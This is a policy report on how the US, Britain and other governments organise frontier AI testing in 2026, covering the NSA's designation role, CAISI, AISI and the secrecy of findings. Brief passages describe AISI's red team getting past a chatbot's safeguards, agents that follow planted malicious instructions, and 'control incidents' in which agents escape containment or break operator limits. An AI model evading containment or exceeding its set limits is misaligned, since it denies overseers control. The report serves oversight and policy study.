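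The Treasury is a surprising choice, since its experience of cyber defence comes mainly from banking. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) suggests that the Treasury was filling a gap left when the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

The NSA's director then makes the determination, and here Commerce drops off the list of those to consult.

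| Step | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test and work out the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST's director |
| Make the "covered frontier model" determination | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, other Defense Department officials as appropriate |
| Give the government early access | Developer, if it chooses | Nobody named |
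| Choose the trusted partners | Developer and government together | Nobody named |

The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous because it follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold or to the judgement on each model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean the judgement on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both powers. On either reading, nobody outside the national security agencies and the White House has a formal say in the final decision.

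NIST's director could still ask CAISI to help with the test, but the order does not require it. Some officials thought a new group was getting work CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal.

#### What the 30 days allow

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from that release, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release, which might come considerably later.

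The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider threats and permitted use, and the order leaves the details to the programme's designers. Those details matter because the order itself neither permits nor forbids offensive use. Rosen and O'Brien include a comment from their colleague Theo Bearman, who assumed that the government would both test the models and use them for defence during the window.

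The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Hospitals that felt left out of Project Glasswing could therefore benefit from a programme that an intelligence agency helps to run. A separate section sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities uncovered by this work.

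#### What the order forbids

Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Formally, a developer can refuse to take part, or can hand over a model and then release it against the government's advice.

In practice the government has other ways to stop a release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, before the classified test existed, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps, and the Anthropic episode made that more likely.

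### A label that developers cannot contest

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology policy group, pointed out that the system is only partly voluntary. A company can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still apply the label, using a test that the company cannot see or contest. The government shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The label has no direct legal consequence, which weakens the objection somewhat. But officials could use it to justify an export restriction, and customers might treat it as a warning or a mark of quality. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no formal way to get the label corrected.

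There is a good reason to keep the test itself classified. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the NSA's role but accepts that publishing the test could reveal which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers might also train their models to score well on it, or to score badly on purpose.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise modeled on export law, under which regulators have long published the encryption key lengths that trigger a review but kept their assessment methods classified. Doing the same for AI would let a developer predict, before training ends, whether the government will review its model. De Mooy also wants developers to receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

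This comparison is imperfect because hacking ability has no equivalent of key length. Earlier rules used the amount of computing spent on training, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can improve a model afterwards with very little extra computing. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, one contributor adds that a model can look unremarkable alone and become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. Giving reasons and allowing an appeal therefore seem more achievable than publishing a number, and neither would expose the test questions.

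The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations as an outside check, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers being evaluated. However, the NSA's parent department funds several of them, so they might catch technical errors but be reluctant to challenge the agency.

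### The August 2026 framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, White House staff showed the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government had no plans to publish it, so the details below come from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

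According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them. Officials asked for versions close to launch because an early version might perform quite differently from the released product. Various administration officials would review the models, with no single agency in charge.

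The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, this would be an unusually strong condition for a voluntary programme, since AI companies often use their best models internally before anyone else gets them.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and it explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

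*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, makes a practical argument for the exemption, saying that closed and open models have different life cycles and security properties, so a single checkpoint would produce paperwork without equal protection. Secure storage and access logs do become pointless once a developer has published the weights.

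An open model can be tested before publication like any other, though, and a warning is most useful then because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, as Nolan notes, but their makers would have been very unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. The main loss is early access to American open models. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Meanwhile, CAISI could still test open models, as it had done with China's Kimi K3 in July.

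### The NSA as judge and customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba described extensive talks with leading developers but did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

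Trump had encouraged this in a separate June directive, which ordered defense and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. It also ordered the NSA's head and the defense secretary to help willing companies protect their models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

The NSA therefore judges which models are dangerous, helps to guard them, and wants to use them. It was reportedly already using Mythos. This conflict of interest could distort its judgement in either direction. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low so that more models qualify, but it also has a reason to avoid upsetting a supplier with an unwelcome designation. Neither distortion has been shown to have happened, but outsiders would struggle to notice one because the test and the threshold are both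 classified.

The NSA, the country's main hacking agency, also depends on civilian decisions. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, apparently as a side effect.

### Who should lead?

The first argument for the NSA is its experience. Its staff attack and defend networks, and they learn from its intelligence gathering what foreign hackers are trying to do. A tester without that knowledge could spend weeks measuring a skill that attackers already have, or overlook one that they badly need. The NSA is also used to guarding secrets, which matters because models without safeguards are worth stealing.

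These advantages have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the intelligence agencies lacked enough cutting-edge chips to run the largest models on their own secure systems. CAISI's agreements already allowed classified testing, and the NSA had belonged to TRAINS from the start. The NSA's expertise and secure buildings are good reasons for it to take part in testing, but not necessarily for it to be in charge. According to Gold, some people in the discussions thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

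Commerce's case rests on the programme being voluntary. Much of the industry regards CAISI as its natural contact in government, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the "right institutional home" in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Companies must trust the tester with their most valuable product, and they may trust a measurement agency more than a spy agency. Hickok similarly argues that very few foreign governments would rely on the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

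American AI developers have not publicly withdrawn from testing. Ferren and Nguyen expected them to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules, and Kosiba's account of extensive talks is consistent with this. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not always friendly to developers either, as it imposed the export restrictions on Anthropic.

Commerce has a stronger case for testing risks other than hacking. Section 3 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify for designation. Bearman wanted the designation to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, as well as the automation of AI research. Commerce already works on subjects other than hacking. CAISI's agreement with Scale produced DualChem, and NIST opened a testing programme in July that starts with quantum science,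 genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The NSA has no obvious advantage in any of these subjects.

The main argument against relying on CAISI is its small size. Gold put its staff at roughly 30, too few to test every important model for all these risks without the other members of TRAINS.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House in June asking it to let CAISI and the NSA work together. He praised the NSA's cyber expertise, called CAISI a trusted resource for AI developers, and objected to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted to go further and put frontier AI oversight in a civilian-led system.

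Budd's approach resembles the division of labour in Biden's memorandum and seems the better one for testing. The NSA would run the classified hacking tests, and CAISI would deal with the companies and cover the other risks. But an agency that wants to use the models should not make the final decision on which ones to designate as dangerous, so a body outside the Defense Department should at least be able to review its decisions.

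### Joint guidance in October

The agencies could work together on narrower subjects. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Executive Gov, CAISI developed them with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, drawing on its own experience of testing frontier models securely.

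The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. The National Law Review explains that the AI system itself causes a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident someone attacks a computer system. If a hostile outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. The July incident during AISI's cyber tests seems to meet the definition.

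The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their containment. They should protect the monitoring system from the agents it monitors, shut down any agent that misbehaves, and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also keep whatever model weights, logs and records of the agent's reasoning an investigation needs.

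After filing any legally required reports, developers can voluntarily share incident details with both CAISI and the NSA's centre. This makes sense for safety because the two see different parts of the problem. But the NSA could also learn a working method of intrusion from an incident report, as it could from the attack logs of an evaluation.

NIST continued its public work on standards. In November it reported on a workshop of more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants found that ordinary monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services.

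### The Super Intelligence Force and the position in December 2026

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new taskforce, the Super Intelligence Force. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

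None of these people runs the Commerce Department or NIST. Choosing Clayton gives the intelligence community the kind of coordinating role that Commerce officials resisted in May, although the force is not a testing centre. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. In early November, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others hoped for more prominence and money. CAISI had no permanent director, so NIST's head was filling in. One director had lost the job within days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

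At the start of December 2026, CAISI still has its agreements with the developers and its place in Commerce, but no settled leadership. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the power of designation, and the White House has growing influence over both bodies. Congress has not yet passed a law assigning the work to anyone. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the government's role in AI within 120 days of its creation, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, which means by around the start of February 2027.

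## How Britain and its partners connect AI institutes to defence and intelligence

Britain has left AI testing with a civilian institute, AISI, while in the United States authority over testing has moved toward the NSA. British intelligence agencies have gained access to at least one important model through AISI. But AISI cannot make companies hand over anything, so it depends on the goodwill of developers and, since the summer of 2026, increasingly on that of the US government.

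### AISI's place in government

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, although its website still names DSIT, its former department. The government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that it was putting the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Downing Street's staff and a taskforce on AI strategy. The Cabinet Office has long housed the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret reporting for ministers, so the move brought AISI closer to intelligence officials as well as to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still speaks for the institute.

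Henry de Zoete has been AISI's director since August, when Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer. Both signed as directors in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI published on 30 November. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

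None of the three is known for an intelligence career, unlike de Zoete's predecessor, Adam Beaumont, who joined from GCHQ in autumn 2025 and has since returned there. AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted the appointment as a step away from safety and toward security and defence. De Zoete's appointment suggests that this direction is less settled than it seemed.

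The upheaval has caused problems. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute, then waited almost two months for a reply that offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". A change of director and department may explain the delay, but a public body that is slow to meet MPs loses some of the openness that distinguishes it from an intelligence agency.

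### Research without regulatory power

AISI's job is to test models, tell governments what it finds and help developers fix weaknesses. It cannot block a release, fine a company or demand documents. Asked in the House of Lords about binding powers, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

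Developers cooperate partly because they get free expert help. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes how AISI's red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team gives such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

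Developers choose what to share in return, and how much they share is less clear. The same article reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These could both be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

AISI has much more funding than CAISI, its American counterpart. The Indian Express reports £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing for AISI, against about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. Those figures exaggerate the gap, because the British total seems to cover several years. AISI's annual funding is £66 million (about $88 million at the same exchange rate), roughly nine times CAISI's. AISI also has more than three times as many technical staff as CAISI has staff in total.

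AISI's budget gives it some independence, since it can build its own test networks and hire its own specialists, at salaries of up to £145,000 outside the senior leadership. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. But its budget gives it no control over American companies, and CAISI has the advantage of being part of the government that can restrict those companies' exports.

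### The defence, intelligence and police partners

AISI works with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, on what ministers call "dual-use scientific capabilities", chiefly the chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. "Dual-use" here means helpful or harmful rather than civilian or military, although Dstl is a military body. Dstl runs Porton Down, Britain's main centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons, so it employs people who can judge whether a model's answer would work, expertise that few civilian bodies could provide.

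GCHQ's NCSC helps AISI plan its hacking tests. AISI can also draw on the same expertise through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership the government set up in 2024 to study threats to and from AI systems. Its members include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and universities.

AISI works with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI. According to AISI, its researchers and government partners wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded the questions many times, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI also plans to work with developers and the police to study how people actually use AI for crime. That could improve safeguards, but it would bring the institute closer to police intelligence work,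 because the study would use records of what real users typed.

Public accounts of these partnerships explain what AISI gains much better than what it gives in return. Dstl's advice on whether a recipe would work makes a safety test more accurate. If Dstl also receives the test questions, the full answers and the model itself, the partnership also serves defence research.

### What changed in February 2025

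Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders. His two main reasons, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, were that the word "security" matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

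Ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a statement to MPs, Kyle presented the new name as a better description of priorities that the team had "always focussed on" (repeated by a minister in the Lords; UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

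That account of continuity is only partly right. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle removed the bias and misinformation end of that range, but AISI's research agenda of May 2025 still covered loss of control, manipulation of people and the effects of AI on society. The institute therefore kept more of its safety work than its new name suggests.

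Besides adding the criminal misuse team and the work with Dstl, Kyle instructed the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. He told the Munich audience that the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies. The testing probably matters more than the change of name, because it gave a civilian research institute ongoing work intended mainly for governments.

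#### The critics and the reply

UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, expressed disappointment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the Dstl partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier models within defence and intelligence. She argued that such models have their own security holes and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it.

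Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but worried that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would pass the models as safe before they were ready for military use. She wanted independent evaluation, as for other safety-critical systems, with no partnerships between the testers and the industry.

Those on AISI's side reply that catastrophic misuse is a security matter. Hogarth said in DSIT's press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. The reply is convincing on misuse, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent is a problem for the police, the army and the intelligence services, and it would be odd to study that danger without the people who track terrorists.

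It doesn't answer Khlaaf's main objection, though, which was about whether the models are safe enough for soldiers to rely on. Testing whether a model can help an attacker provides little evidence about whether it will misread an intelligence report or leak one. Even if AISI does excellent work on misuse, the Ministry of Defence could still have no independent assessment of its own AI systems.

Her demand for distance from industry is harder to meet. AISI has been a critical partner, finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it gets those models, often with reduced safeguards, by cooperating with the companies that make them. Without that cooperation, it would need legal powers it lacks or have to wait for the public versions.

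### How Mythos Preview reached British intelligence

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, giving the public an assessment from outside the company. Security experts cited the findings widely.

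Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos and that the agency's British counterparts said they had access to it through AISI. The NSA's nearest British counterpart is GCHQ.

"Access" could mean several things. GCHQ staff might have sat with AISI's testers and suggested tasks, or read the full results, both of which are ordinary cooperation on a safety test. They might also have put their own questions to the model, about British government networks or foreign ones. If GCHQ could use the model for its own purposes, AISI was also supplying it to an agency that breaks into networks. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

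There is a good defensive case for giving the NCSC access to Mythos. The NCSC advises all British organisations on what to repair first, and hardly any of them could try the model in April. It could give better advice after seeing the model work than after reading a summary. But a developer that lends a model to a safety institute has not necessarily agreed to supply it to an intelligence agency. An agreement that named the permitted users and purposes, and required a log of every request, would let the NCSC learn what it needs and let Anthropic check that nobody had broken the terms.

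This route also makes AISI's access more valuable to the British state and more sensitive abroad. Officials in Washington who see AISI as a channel to GCHQ may treat its testers' requests as coming from a foreign, though closely allied, intelligence service.

### The Mythos 5.1 episode

By June AISI had received early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A minister told the Lords that only a handful of organisations had received both before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The House was debating the matter because the US government had just made Anthropic cut off foreign users. One peer complained that the company had been given less than 90 minutes to do so.

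Washington later lifted the restriction, but on 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only approved American organisations received the model, which is aimed at cybersecurity and the life sciences. It had relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

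Anthropic said publicly that it was working with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. It did not explain why AISI had to wait. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked for the delay, but nobody confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story. British national security officials worried that such delays would become a pattern. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

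The Cabinet Office was calmer in public. A spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This was a fair point, since missing one model did not amount to a general ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" and added that the developers were American companies.

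If that was the policy, it was a policy of delay, because AISI received Astra before its release and later tested GPT-6.2 Astra as well. But a delay can still defeat the purpose of a test. If AISI finds a flaw in a safeguard early enough, the developer can fix it before launch, whereas after launch criminals can learn of the flaw from the same finding.

#### What a law could and could not fix

One remedy is to make testing compulsory. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for AISI to be given a basis in law and for advanced AI to require a licence (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Narayan has said he would consider a legal requirement to test models before deployment if it seemed helpful, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

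Such a law would help if a company refused to cooperate, since Britain could make testing a condition of selling in the country. It would do much less against a US order forbidding the company to share the model. The company would have to obey the order and could at most postpone its British launch, leaving British customers without the product and AISI still unable to test it. The law might not cover a model offered only to American organisations.

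Britain cannot easily replace the American models either. The government is putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, a serious sum for a national programme but small compared with what the leading developers spend. So for the next few years, early access is likely to depend more on relations with Washington than on anything Parliament writes into AISI's mandate. A firm agreement between the two governments on when AISI receives a model and what GCHQ may do with it would address both sides' concerns more directly.

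### Civilian character elsewhere

Other governments have set up bodies that look more civilian than AISI, and some of these have stronger powers. The table shows how they compare on the same four tests of civilian character.

| Body | Legal mandate | Money and staff | Publication | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research under the innovation ministry; no regulatory power | C$50 million over five years; federal and university scientists | Mostly open research | Parliament, through the minister |
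| Japan AI Safety Institute | Guidance and test methods, within a public IT agency; no regulatory power | Staff from government and companies | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | The Diet (parliament), through ministers |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research at a university; no regulatory power | State research grants; university staff | Research and joint-test reports | Parliament, through ministers |
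| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | European Commission budget and officials | Guidance and codes of practice; company files stay confidential | European Parliament and EU courts |

Civilian AI institutes can still have ties to defence and intelligence. Japan's institute answers to a group of ministries that includes the Defence Ministry. In Canada, as in Britain, the national cyber security centre is part of the signals intelligence agency, so the AI institute must turn to an intelligence agency when it wants the government's best advice on hacking.

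The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the four. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. Yet in April Anthropic chose AISI, which has none of these powers, as the one foreign government body to test Mythos. The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and Anthropic had not done that with Mythos. For an unreleased model, AISI's technical skill and the close relationship between the British and US governments turned out to matter more than the power to fine.

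The EU also has no signals intelligence agency, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. This makes its AI Office easier to trust as a civilian body than Britain's AI institute, but less likely to learn what hostile hackers are doing.

### The international network and its limits

Many of these bodies meet in a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from their institutes' names, and it describes fairly well what the members can do together.

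AI institutes can share methods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a joint exercise from July 2025 in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. If two institutes give the same model the same task and get different scores, they can look for the cause in the language, the software around the model or the grading. None of this requires secret information, and anyone can download Inspect, AISI's evaluation software.

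Some pairs of governments cooperate more closely. Britain's agreement with Australia provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models as well, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

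A government that receives a classified result from another country normally needs that country's permission before passing it on, and the people who read it need security clearance. The network has no common clearance system. A developer's confidentiality terms can also stop AISI from sharing unclassified results.

The network's members also differ in their intelligence and defence ties. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance whose fifth member, New Zealand, was not among the network's founders. Australia, Britain and the United States also work together on military AI and quantum technology under the AUKUS pact. France is a NATO ally but is not in the Five Eyes. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, while Singapore and Kenya have looser ties.

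If AISI found that a new model could reliably break into a common type of hospital system, it could send Australia the details through secure channels that have existed for decades. Japan might get a shorter warning and Kenya only the public advice, although hospitals in all three countries could be running the same software. The Five Eyes countries can share such findings quickly because they have long experience of keeping each other's secrets, which is a real benefit. The drawback is that partners outside the group help develop the tests but may not see the most important results.

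Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing two versions of a warning. In the shorter one, they leave out how they know and how the attack works, but explain what to fix. AISI could do the same for the whole network. In the Mythos 5.1 episode, though, even Five Eyes membership did not guarantee Britain early access to an American model.

### China's military-civil fusion

China took part in the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and has since formed a safety institute, but it was not a founding member of the network. One reason is its policy of military-civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. A commission he chairs has directed the policy since 2017. It is meant to let the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, staff and facilities, so that a university laboratory or a private company can contribute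 to military projects and benefit from military research. A separate 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

This makes it risky for a Western institute to share anything of military value. A hacking test that AISI sent to a civilian laboratory in Beijing could reach the Chinese armed forces, and the laboratory might be unable to refuse to hand it over. The same suspicion applies to Chinese commercial models coming the other way, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

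China's civilian and military sectors are not completely fused. Beijing created its fusion policy because barriers between the two were slowing it down, and many Chinese companies sell only to ordinary customers. The policy therefore doesn't prove that every laboratory works for the army.

A Chinese official could also call it military-civil fusion when Anthropic's engineers work at the NSA, or when a British safety institute works with Dstl and gives intelligence officials access to a model. The comparison has some force, but an important difference is that Chinese companies are less free to refuse their government. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and fought the department in court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same. American companies' freedom also has limits, as the sudden export restrictions in June showed.

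Some cooperation with China is possible without much trust. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its operators, or for shutting down an agent that ignores its limits, are less useful to an attacker than a working hacking test, and China would benefit from them. AISI already publishes some research of this kind, and Chinese researchers can read it without any agreement between the two governments.

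## What secrecy does to safety findings and outside checks

In early June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among them, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. The pause was to last while agencies implemented the order, but some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. CAISI kept evaluating models and working with other agencies, so officials could still learn what a new model could do, but hospitals, software buyers and outside researchers could not.

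### What CAISI published before and after the halt

CAISI published only a few of its 40-odd evaluations. In late 2024, it released joint reports with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its later public assessments were mainly of Chinese models.

The best known of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* from September 2025, ranked the Chinese developer's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Two months later CAISI judged a Moonshot model the most capable Chinese model yet (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In May 2026 it put DeepSeek's next flagship about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital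 Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

Publication partly resumed in July, when CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST has also released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

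In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, two subjects that Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned to it. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing. In November AP reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That claim was too broad, since on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps a person do something (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

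CAISI therefore still publishes testing methods and some findings about Chinese models' hacking capabilities, but it appears not to have published an assessment of an American model since the halt. The reported reason for the pause no longer explains this gap, because the White House finished the order's testing framework by the start of August. The selection also makes the remaining reports less convincing, even if every number in them is right, because a government that publishes only the weaknesses of its rival's products seems to be promoting its own.

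### The framework that only companies have read

The White House showed the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August and kept it from everyone else. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House would not say which organisations could become "trusted partners" with early access to new models, or whether any foreign government might qualify. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

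Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even admit that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, argued that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law.

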